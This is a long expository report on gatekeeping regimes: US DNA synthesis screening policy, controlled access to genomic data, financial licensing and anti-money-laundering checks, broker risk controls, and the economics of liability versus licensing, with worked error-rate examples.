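In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). ("Nucleic acid" covers DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) From 26 April 2025, laboratories with federal money for life sciences research were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework, as a condition of that funding, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) explains. A buyer could rely on a statement on the supplier's website, and nobody had to test whether it was true.

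Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, a university could reasonably have concluded either that the framework was gone or that it still stood. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* said the administration had scrapped it, while Ram still expected its stricter standard to begin in October 2026.

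The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe its main terms. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls, and CITI Program trains research staff.) The policy takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027. The table compares it with the 2024 framework. Rutgers University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) list the duties under that earlier framework.

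| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Length that triggers screening | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | Only screeners that a federal standards agency has verified |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | A place on a public federal list |
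| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Checks when the machine is sold | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

The largest change is that a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will test the screening by trying to get dangerous orders past screeners and suppliers. NIST will also write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The supplier must still verify its customers and decide whether to ship. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, who may then notice if a refused customer tries another company.

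Laboratory DNA synthesisers need their own rule because their owners can make sequences without ordering each one. The 2026 policy requires a check built into the machine, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The software that authorises jobs also controls access, and the owner may have a motive and the opportunity to disable it.

A laboratory that breaks the policy can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to control purchasing. A company with no federal money faces none of these penalties and can still buy from a supplier that does no checks. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to start checking. Federal export law requires licences to send some genetic material abroad, but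 it does not cover domestic sales.

The policy therefore does not make screening a licence condition for the whole industry. A future president could also revise it without Congress, and NIST's work depends on available funding. Two bills would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) reports. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI was urging Congress to combine them early in the term that starts in January 2027.

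Support for a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* reports that scientists, security experts and the heads of leading AI companies signed a letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Difficult details remain, such as how short a piece of DNA is worth checking. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, argue that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because there are new ways to assemble short pieces. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports screening, but they concede that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. Shorter pieces match more organisms by chance, so checking them will produce more false alarms unless the software improves.

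### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government published voluntary screening guidance for synthetic DNA in October 2024. It advises suppliers to check sequences and customers, and advises laboratories to buy from suppliers that do. Britain has had binding rules for organisms since 2001. Anyone who plans to keep a listed pathogen or toxin must notify the government first, and the police can ask who has access. This is closer to a general permit than the American system is, because the holder gives notice instead of waiting for approval.

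In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for sellers of certain synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

Differences between countries' rules matter because DNA is easy to post. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, beyond the direct reach of American or European law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt American standards without a treaty. That seems likely for companies that want to sell to American universities, but market access would not affect a small supplier that sells only locally.

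### Permission to use genomic data

Some gatekeepers in biology control access to information. Researchers who study inherited disease need the genetic data of thousands of people, many of whom agreed to take part only in certain kinds of research. Archives remove names, but a genome can still identify someone. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that a group's combined genetic statistics could sometimes reveal whether a particular person was in the group. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had published such statistics openly, then required researchers to apply for access to them.

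At the NIH, a data access committee of government staff decides on each request for data. A researcher describes the project, names the colleagues who will use the data and gets an official at her institution to sign the request. The committee mainly considers whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. If they gave their data only for diabetes research, a study of schizophrenia cannot use it, however good the study is. The committee checks identity and purpose, much as a DNA supplier does, but it also acts for the people who gave the data.

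The researcher must promise to keep the data secure, not to pass it on and not to identify anyone in it. Approval lasts a year, and she can apply to renew it. Since April 2025 the NIH has also refused access to institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, whatever the project. The NIH offers no stricter check that would let an honest researcher in one of those countries qualify.

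Once she has approval, she may be able to download the data to her university's computers. The committee can later end her access and bar her from future data, but it cannot take back the files. When the project ends, she and her institution confirm that they have deleted the files. The committee has no practical way to search for a copy on an old laptop, so it is in the same position as a developer that has released a model's weights. It also cannot make a leaked copy harmless, because a participant's genome cannot be replaced like a stolen card number, and the data also reveals something about the participant's relatives.

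Some large collections have therefore stopped most downloads. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, moved researchers to an online platform where they run their analyses and export the results. The platform's managers can record what each person does and close an account the same day. A dishonest user might still hide individual records among the results, so the managers have to monitor what users export. Researchers also have to pay for computing on the platform, even if their university has idle machines.

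## The written rules for banking and trading

A bank must carry out know-your-customer checks, unlike a DNA supplier with only private customers. Finance requires permission at three points: before a firm opens, when it accepts a customer, and when it connects to systems that other firms depend on, such as a stock exchange or the central bank's payment network.

### Authorising a firm

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to run a regulated financial business without authorisation or an exemption. Banks apply to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The PRA needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it can authorise a bank. Most other firms apply only to the FCA.

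People who want to open a firm that gives investment advice must send the FCA a business plan, financial forecasts, the names of everyone with a large stake and a description of how they will detect rule breaches. They must show that the firm has a UK office, enough money, competent staff, suitable people in charge and a workable business. The FCA must also be able to supervise the firm, so it may reject one owned through a chain of offshore companies even if nobody can show that the owners did anything wrong.

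The permission lists the activities it covers. A firm with permission only to give advice must apply again before it can manage its clients' investments.

In the United States, the founders of a bank apply for a charter either to a state or to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency for national banks. Most banks also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays customers if the bank fails. The founders submit a business plan with at least three years of projections, and the proposed directors and executives submit their fingerprints and details of their careers and personal finances. If the OCC gives preliminary approval, the founders normally have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. Before the bank can take deposits, examiners inspect its staff and systems, and the OCC grants final approval only if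 the bank has met its conditions.

### Fit and proper people

The people who run a British financial firm must be "fit and proper". The FCA considers their honesty and reputation, competence and financial soundness. Whereas the select agent rules bar anyone who falls into one of several fixed categories, the FCA judges each case individually. A conviction counts against a candidate, but the FCA also considers how serious and old it is and whether it matters for the job. This is fairer to someone who shoplifted at 19, and it also lets the FCA reject someone who has no convictions but misled a previous regulator. The disadvantage is that decisions may be inconsistent, as with the suitability checks on Tier 1 laboratory staff.

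The FCA or PRA must approve the most senior managers before they start. The firm first runs a criminal records check and gets references that go back six years. The firm itself approves less senior staff whose work could harm customers, and must renew that approval every year. Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine her personally.

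Some American rules combine fixed criteria with judgement. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires a licence to issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would assess a bank that wants its subsidiary to issue them. The Fed would check whether any officer or director has a disqualifying felony conviction, which is a matter of record. It would also judge the competence, experience and integrity of the officers, directors and main shareholders, along with the issuer's finances and its policy for redeeming tokens.

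### Deadlines and appeals

The FCA has six months to decide on a complete application from a new firm and 12 months if the application is incomplete. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Treasury confirmed plans to shorten these periods through the Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026-27. The limits would fall to four months for complete applications and ten for incomplete ones, and the limit for senior managers would fall from three months to two, according to Cooley's *UK Government Confirms Cross-Cutting Reforms to Financial Services Regulatory Framework*. The FCA has already adopted faster targets, and says it decided 97 per cent of applications within the new deadlines in the last quarter of 2025.

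If the FCA misses a deadline, the firm still has no permission. The applicant loses time and money, but no firm gets permission without being examined. The GENIUS Act, by contrast, treats a substantially complete stablecoin application as approved if regulators don't decide within 120 days. An overworked agency could therefore approve a weak applicant by default, or refuse a good one because it ran out of time to be sure.

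Before refusing a firm, the FCA must give its reasons in writing and let the firm respond. The firm can then take the refusal to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The tribunal can't grant the permission itself, but it can require the FCA to reconsider in light of its findings. In the United States, founders denied a national charter can sue in federal court, where the judge reviews the agency's reasons and does not decide the application afresh.

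### A company opens a bank account

When a new American trading company with the necessary authorisations applies for a bank account, the bank must collect its name, address and taxpayer number. Individuals opening personal accounts must also give their date of birth, and foreigners without a taxpayer number can give a passport number instead.

The bank then has to verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can look at documents, such as a driving licence or a company's registration papers, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. It must also check that the customer is not on a US sanctions list, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. Field experiments have tested how reliably firms ask for proof of identity.

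The bank must also ask for the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under the US rule, these are everyone with at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person who runs it. If the trading company has owners with 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the bank identifies the first two and a manager. It verifies that these are real people, but it can usually accept the company's word about who owns how much. If a company has five equal owners, none of them reaches the threshold, so the bank may learn only the name of a manager.

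### The end of most company-ownership reporting

Congress tried to supplement the banks' checks with a national register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. It planned to let investigators search the register, and to let banks consult it with a customer's consent.

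On 26 March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Weber and Issar, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, 2026). The Treasury also promised to delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Since 14 August, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States have had to report, and they can leave out any American owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*).

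The exemption depends on where the company was formed, which leaves a gap. A foreign investor who registers her foreign company in Delaware may have to report that she owns it, but she does not have to report owning a new company that she forms there.

Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but each bank keeps the answers in its own files. FinCEN can send a suspect's name to thousands of banks and ask whether any has an account for him. Such a search is little help to an investigator trying to find out who owns a suspicious company, unless she also knows where the company banks.

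### Monitoring and suspicious activity reports

A bank estimates how likely each customer is to launder money and investigates the riskier ones more closely, for example by asking where their wealth came from. The law requires stricter checks on some accounts, including accounts for foreign banks and private banking accounts of $1 million or more for foreign customers. If one of these private banking customers is a senior foreign official, the bank must look for signs that the money came from corruption.

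The checks continue after the account opens. Under the Federal Reserve's guidelines on who may have an account with it, a bank's programme against money laundering should include internal controls, independent testing, trained staff and a person in charge. The bank must also understand the purpose of each customer relationship so that it can recognise activity that does not fit.

The trading company might have told the bank to expect a few transfers a month from its broker. If the company starts receiving dozens of payments from strangers and sending the money abroad the same day, the bank's software should alert an employee. If she finds no innocent explanation and the sum is at least $5,000, the bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report within 30 days, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The bank does not need proof of a crime. It must not tell the customer about the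 report, and the law protects it if the customer finds out and sues.

In the United States, reporting a suspicious payment does not freeze the money, and the bank can usually complete the next payment while FinCEN and the police decide whether to investigate. Britain gives the authorities more chance to intervene. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can protect itself from prosecution by asking the National Crime Agency for consent before it proceeds. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait up to another 31 days, during which investigators can ask a court to freeze the funds.

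### One order on its way to an exchange

The trading company now wants to buy and sell shares. Only members can send orders to a stock exchange, so the company uses a broker that is a member, and its orders carry the broker's identifier.

Until 2011 some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks. This "naked" access, as traders called it, saved a fraction of a second, which matters to firms that compete on speed. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about a problem until it was over. Some brokers accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

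The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010 and adopted it in November, ending the practice. On 6 May, between those dates, share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered, which made the danger of fast automated trading easier to see. The rule requires brokers to check every order before it reaches the exchange.

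Suppose the company's software sends an order to buy 300 shares at $20 each, worth $6,000. The broker's system confirms that the order comes from someone authorised to use the connection. It checks that the company is allowed to trade this share and that the order complies with pre-trade rules, such as those on selling borrowed shares. It compares the price with the market, since an offer of $20 for a share that trades at $2 is probably a mistake. It also checks whether the order is unusual in size or has been sent repeatedly. It then adds the $6,000 to what the company already has at stake and rejects the order if the total exceeds the credit limit the broker set in advance. If the order passes, it goes to the exchange, and the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report of any resulting trade.

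Suppose the software malfunctions and sends the same order 1,000 times a second. Each order is small enough to pass on its own, but together they add up to $6 million a second. With a credit limit of $50 million, the broker's system would stop them after about eight seconds, even if it failed to recognise the duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) works through the same malfunction with no controls in place. If it takes two minutes for someone to notice, the company has by then sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

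The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so the trading company cannot raise its own limit. A narrow exception lets a customer that is itself a registered broker take over particular checks that it can do better, for instance because it knows the final customer. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

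The rule requires the broker to choose an appropriate credit limit itself, even though the broker earns more when its customers trade more. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, says it still finds firms with unreasonable limits. Other firms rely on a vendor's software without understanding how it works, or let an exchange set their thresholds. Brokers need the same controls for their own trading, and the controls at the broker Knight Capital failed in 2012.

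### Accounts at the Federal Reserve

Banks pay one another through accounts at the Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks. An institution needs a "master account" to send payments directly. Without one, it has to pay another bank to send them and depends on that bank's willingness to do so.

A banking charter can make an institution eligible for an account at a Federal Reserve Bank but does not guarantee one. Custodia, a Wyoming digital-asset bank, sued after the Kansas City Reserve Bank did not give it an account. It lost, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving in place a ruling that Reserve Banks may refuse legally eligible applicants (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit*, 2026).

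Since 2022 the Reserve Banks have followed common guidelines when deciding whether to open an account. They consider whether the account would create undue risk to the Reserve Bank, other users of the payment system, financial stability or monetary policy, and whether it would help criminals move money. The Federal Reserve sorts applicants into three tiers. Tier 1 is for institutions with federal deposit insurance, which get the lightest review because federal regulators already supervise them closely. Tier 2 institutions have no such insurance, but a federal banking agency supervises them and the Fed oversees any parent company. Tier 3 covers all other eligible institutions, which get the strictest review.

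These tiers depend on how much officials already know about the applicant, not on what the account can do. A Tier 3 applicant that passes could receive the same master account as a large insured bank. In May 2026 the Fed proposed a more limited "payment account" (Hinkle, Natoli and colleagues, 2026, *Request for Comment on Proposed Establishment of a Payment Account*). The Fed would review applications for this account more quickly because it could do less damage.

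| | Master account | Proposed payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the end of the day | No standard limit | A limit based on expected payments, at most $1 billion |
| Credit from the Fed | Available to eligible institutions | None |
| Interest | Paid to eligible institutions | None |
| Payment services | Any that the Reserve Bank approves | Only those that can automatically reject an overdraft |
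| Settling for other institutions through the account | Possible | Prohibited |

The ban on overdrafts works much like the broker's credit limit. If the holder tries to send more than it has, the system rejects the payment, whatever the reason. The ban also makes the account less useful, because holders could not use the Fed's service for batches of routine payments, such as wages and household bills. Those payments can be reversed months later and leave the Fed owed money. Cryptocurrency and payment companies asked the Fed to include the service, but Hinkle and colleagues saw no reasonable way to include it safely. They expect a Reserve Bank to decide on a payment account within 90 days of receiving all the documents, or within 45 days for a Tier 1 institution.

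The Fed also encouraged Reserve Banks to pause decisions on Tier 3 applicants until it finished the plan. Reserve Banks decide on applications without the Board's approval, and by then one had already accepted the cryptocurrency company Kraken, as American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks* notes. In mid-November the payment account was still a proposal. Fed governor Christopher Waller expected the Fed to complete it within weeks (Hill, 2026, *Fed's Waller Says 'Skinny' Master Account Plan Nearing Finish*).

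### Private checks and public penalties

The bank checks who owns the trading company, and the broker checks each order. No official has to meet the company's customers or look at its orders before they reach the exchange. A Reserve Bank mainly confirms that the bank has a suitable programme for checking people. The government writes the rules, examines the firms and punishes those that fail to comply. Penalties include fines, limits on a firm's business and criminal charges, like those TD Bank pleaded guilty to in 2024.

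This arrangement uses what firms already know about their customers and makes them pay for the checks. It also partly addresses the weakness Kraakman saw in private gatekeepers, because a second bank has the same legal duties as the one that refused a customer and faces the same penalties. The second bank may still not know about the refusal. American banks are allowed but not required to share suspicions of money laundering with one another, and the first bank's report to FinCEN is secret.

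The penalties also affect honest customers. A regulator may fine a bank for serving a money launderer but will rarely fine it for turning away a shopkeeper whose business looks unusual. If the shopkeeper's account earns little, closing it can be the cheapest way to avoid a fine, and banks have closed many legitimate customers' accounts.

The rules have different aims, and a check can achieve one but not another. The fit-and-proper test is meant to exclude unsuitable people, which works only if officials can recognise them in advance. Identity records and suspicious activity reports serve mainly to make people traceable. A bank may unknowingly accept a fraudster, but the police can still find her and follow the money unless she used a stolen identity.

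Credit limits and overdraft bans restrict the damage without requiring the gatekeeper to know what anyone intends. The broker's system stops the runaway orders after eight seconds whether the cause is a programming error or sabotage. Such a limit is useful only if the harm grows with something a computer can count. Trading losses grow with the value of the orders, but a transfer of a few hundred dollars can pay for a terrorist attack.

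Sometimes a bank has to choose between these aims. If it closes a suspicious account, it excludes the customer, but the police can no longer watch how he uses it. American law enforcement agencies can therefore ask a bank in writing to keep an account open, and since 2021 federal law has protected banks from penalties for complying.

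## What economic theory says about permission and penalties

A bank that expects a fine for serving a money launderer has a reason to check its customers even when no inspector is watching. If the prospect of paying for harm always made people careful enough, governments could do without licences. Anyone could keep plague bacteria, and whoever caused an outbreak would compensate the victims. Economists have tried to work out when the prospect of paying is enough and when an authority needs to act before harm occurs.

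### Paying for harm

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Courts mainly apply strict liability to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

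Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident would cause harm valued at *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability the company pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it wants to minimise the same sum. No official needs to understand the company's business, and a court only has to measure the damage after an accident.

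A company will spend too little on safety if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause or if victims might not sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the company expects an accident to cost it the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a laboratory with $2 million in assets could cause $100 million of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of escaping a lawsuit. An accident would cost it $1 million on average. If a $50,000 ventilation system cut the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm but save the laboratory only $10,000, so the laboratory would not buy it.

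Courts can make up for missed lawsuits by increasing damages. If victims identify only one culprit in four, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive to avoid causing it. Higher damages do not work, however, against someone who could not pay even the original amount.

A regulator can instead require a minimum level of care before anyone may start, as licensing authorities do. The requirement applies equally to applicants who are poor or hard to sue. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each applicant could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk applicants then spend too much on precautions and high-risk applicants too little. Regulation does better than liability when applicants pose similar risks, or when they have few assets or would probably escape a lawsuit.

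Shavell found that regulation and liability often work best together. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the applicants who could do the most harm will exceed it to avoid being sued. If the possible harm is far beyond anyone's assets, liability adds nothing, and the regulator must set the standard as high as if nobody could sue.

Courts also make mistakes, and a company that fears a wrongful judgment may abandon a useful project. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that a regulator could assess the risk beforehand and set a safety standard, and that compliance should then reduce or remove the company's liability. A licence that limits liability in this way could therefore encourage useful projects as well as restrict dangerous ones.

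Negligence law and standards of care do not limit how much of an activity takes place. Even if every laboratory takes proper care, doubling the number of laboratories will roughly double the number of accidents. To limit this growth, an authority has to look beyond applicants' safety procedures, for example by asking why they need a pathogen.

All these results concern accidents. A person who wants to start an epidemic does not weigh the cost of precautions against the damages he might owe. Prison may deter him if he expects to survive and be caught. Otherwise, penalties can deter only the people who might supply or employ him. This is one reason to fine banks over their customers' crimes.

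### Sources, pathogens and bank accounts

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Officials know a great deal about radioactive sources. The danger depends mainly on the material and its quantity, so one set of rules can suit hundreds of similar companies. A microbiologist usually understands her own experiments better than an inspector does, but she knows less than the FBI about whether a new colleague has links to terrorists. Similarly, a bank sees the payments on an account, while the police know who the suspects are. Shavell extended his model to cases where each side knows something the other does not. In these cases, regulation can also correct for people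 who underestimate the risk.

Limited ability to pay is a clear reason to license access to radioactive materials and pathogens. A small well-logging company could not pay the billions of dollars in costs that the GAO feared from a dirty bomb, and no university could pay for an epidemic. The NRC's clean-up guarantees address the much smaller problem of abandoned radioactive sources. A large bank can pay a heavy fine, even though the launderer it served may have hidden his money, but it could not compensate for the harm from a terrorist attack that one of its customers financed.

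Those responsible for harm can escape a lawsuit most easily when it involves a pathogen. People who fall ill seldom know where the infection began, and a laboratory leak can be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. Radiation can cause cancer years after exposure, when the victim may no longer be able to prove the cause. Laundered money passes through several accounts, and its victims may never learn which banks handled it. Licensing can make liability more effective in these cases, because records of who held a radioactive source or opened an account help victims and prosecutors find the person responsible.

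Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator must examine everyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that an investigation after an accident should usually be more detailed than a routine inspection. The saving disappears once accidents are common, because victims' lawsuits are expensive. By some estimates Shavell cites, these lawsuits cost at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

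The cost argument conflicts with the argument about ability to pay. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, lawsuits are the better way to control very unlikely events, because regulating them is slow and expensive. That is reasonable for a faulty ladder. An epidemic from a laboratory is also very unlikely, but nobody could pay for the damage, so relying on lawsuits would save money on inspectors but leave almost no deterrent.

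The case for licensing radioactive sources and pathogens is therefore strong. Officials could not approve every bank account because there are too many, which supports the current practice of licensing banks and penalising them for poor checks. Shavell thought societies had broadly made rational choices between liability and regulation. He inferred this from the usual features of each activity, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates would be.

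### Who benefits from a minimum standard

Licensing can also protect customers. *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) studies markets where sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers don't. Patients who cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one will pay both the same fee. The best surgeons may then leave for better-paid work, so average quality falls and patients become willing to pay less. A minimum standard excludes the worst surgeons and can make it worthwhile for good ones to stay.

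Leland found that minimum quality standards improve welfare in some cases, though they are not generally the ideal solution. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but showed that a standard may or may not help. Under different assumptions about what suppliers give up by staying in the market, quality need not be too low without a standard. Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's paper notes that certification may also be better than licensing. A certificate tells patients which surgeons have passed a test but leaves them free to choose one who has not.

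This reasoning suits bank charters, because few depositors can judge whether a bank is sound. It applies less well to synthetic DNA, because a biologist can test whether she received the right molecule, and the people at risk from poor screening took no part in the sale. A certificate would not protect them, because a buyer who wanted to avoid screening would use it to see which suppliers screen and then buy from one that doesn't.

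Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, since fewer competitors mean higher fees. Stigler (1971) went much further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, claiming that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese explain that Stigler saw regulation as a product that firms obtain from government, partly to keep competitors out.

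The explanation, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million customers $1 each and gives ten established firms an extra $1 million each. Few customers would write a letter to save $1, but each firm would have good reason to pay for a lobbyist to protect its $1 million.

Stigler's rule is too sweeping, as another essay in ProMarket argues. A regulation can make people safer and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, including the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Established companies can afford the trials far more easily than small ones. Large DNA suppliers' commercial interest in compulsory screening is therefore a reason to check whether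 each requirement reduces the danger or only raises small competitors' costs.

Making the licensing agency independent of the industry can limit the influence of established firms. An independent agency doesn't share their incentive to set the standard too high, and courts can review its refusals. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* supports this indirectly, finding that results depend more on how an institution works, such as whether anyone can contest its decisions, than on whether it is a regulator or a court. Congress made one such change when it separated nuclear licensing from the promotion of nuclear power. But an independent agency still gets much of its technical knowledge from the firms it regulates.

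### One check on a million people

If the earlier example of a strict entry check is made ten times larger, there are 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious. The check still catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the others.

| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants | 90 | 10 |
| Honest applicants | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one in 112 refused applicants is malicious, so the gatekeeper should not treat a refusal as proof of bad intent. The check is still informative, because it reduces the share of malicious people from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 99,000 of those admitted.

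Whether the check is worthwhile depends on its cost and the harm it prevents. If each wrongful refusal costs $1,000 and each check costs $50, the total cost is about $60 million, or $667,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. That would be a low price for preventing an epidemic but far too high for preventing minor fraud.

A more careful review of the people who fail the check can reduce the burden, as when a DNA supplier's staff look at orders that software has flagged. If reviewers clear 95 per cent of honest applicants, wrongful refusals fall from 9,999 to about 500. If they also miss 10 per cent of the malicious ones, nine more get in, for a total of 19.

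### Many suppliers

A refused applicant can try another supplier. If 38 suppliers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly admitting him, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³⁸, or about 98 per cent.

| Suppliers tried | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 38 | 98% | 32% |

To keep his overall chance below 10 per cent, each supplier could make this mistake only about once in 360 attempts.

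The calculation assumes that the suppliers' errors are independent, so that a refusal by one does not make a refusal by the next more likely. In practice, the quality of a forgery may determine whether it fools all the suppliers or none of them. If all 38 suppliers used the same software and always reached the same decision, his chance would stay at 10 per cent. The true figure probably lies between that and the calculated one. If the suppliers did share software, anyone who discovered how to deceive it could also deceive all of them.

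Suppliers can reduce the danger by sharing records of refusals. If every supplier rejects anyone another has refused, the applicant has only one attempt and his chance falls to 10 per cent. Even if each refusal has only a 50 per cent chance of shutting him out everywhere, he succeeds about 18 per cent of the time. He could weaken the system by using a new identity for each application or applying to all the suppliers on the same day.

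This protection harms honest applicants who are refused by mistake. Without shared records, the 9,999 people wrongly refused in the earlier example could apply to a second supplier, which would refuse only about 100 of them if its errors were independent of the first supplier's. With shared records, all 9,999 remain shut out unless somebody corrects the mistake. A shared list therefore needs a quick appeals process, which may not be necessary for a single supplier's refusals.

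### Displacement

Economists would also expect some people to avoid the gatekeepers. In Shavell's model, nobody can begin the activity without meeting the regulator's standard. In reality, a person can weigh the trouble and risk of applying against those of using an unlicensed source, such as a thief, a foreign supplier or a freely downloadable AI model. Making the licence harder to obtain makes the unlicensed source relatively more attractive, and switching to it is called displacement.

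Suppose that 60 of the 100 malicious people go straight to an unlicensed source and get the capability. The other 40 apply for a licence, and the check refuses 36 and admits four. The gatekeeper could truthfully report that it stopped 90 per cent of malicious applicants, but 64 of the 100 people now have the capability, and the 36 it refused may also turn to the unlicensed source. If a stricter check stopped 95 per cent of malicious applicants but drove another 20 people to the unlicensed source, 81 would have the capability.

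The amount of displacement depends on how good the unlicensed alternative is. Few people can make a strong radioactive source, so someone who cannot get a licence would have to steal a source, find an abandoned one or persuade a holder to sell. Money is easier to move without a bank, for example as cash. Displacement can leave the public better off than open access would if the unlicensed alternative is slow, unreliable or under police surveillance.

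Honest people may switch too. A small company that finds the application too expensive might buy from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen its customers. Such purchases help keep that supplier in business and make malicious buyers harder to notice. A moderate standard that most people meet could therefore prevent more harm from careless users than a strict one that many avoid.

### The missing numbers

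Investigators cannot derive the error rates in these examples from theory, but they can estimate some of them by submitting fictitious applications. The number of malicious people is much harder to estimate, because those the check deterred never applied and those it wrongly admitted look like everyone else.

The gatekeeper could not tell from the number of refusals whether it had stopped 90 malicious people or none. It would expect 10,089 refusals if 100 of the million applicants were malicious and 10,000 if none were, and chance alone could easily move the total by 100 in either direction.

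## Tests with fictitious applicants

A gatekeeper cannot tell how many of the people it admitted were malicious, so investigators test it with invented applicants they know it should refuse. The GAO has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way in three investigations, published in 2007, 2016 and 2022. Academics have run much larger tests on banks and on the agents who set up companies.

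### A company that existed only on paper

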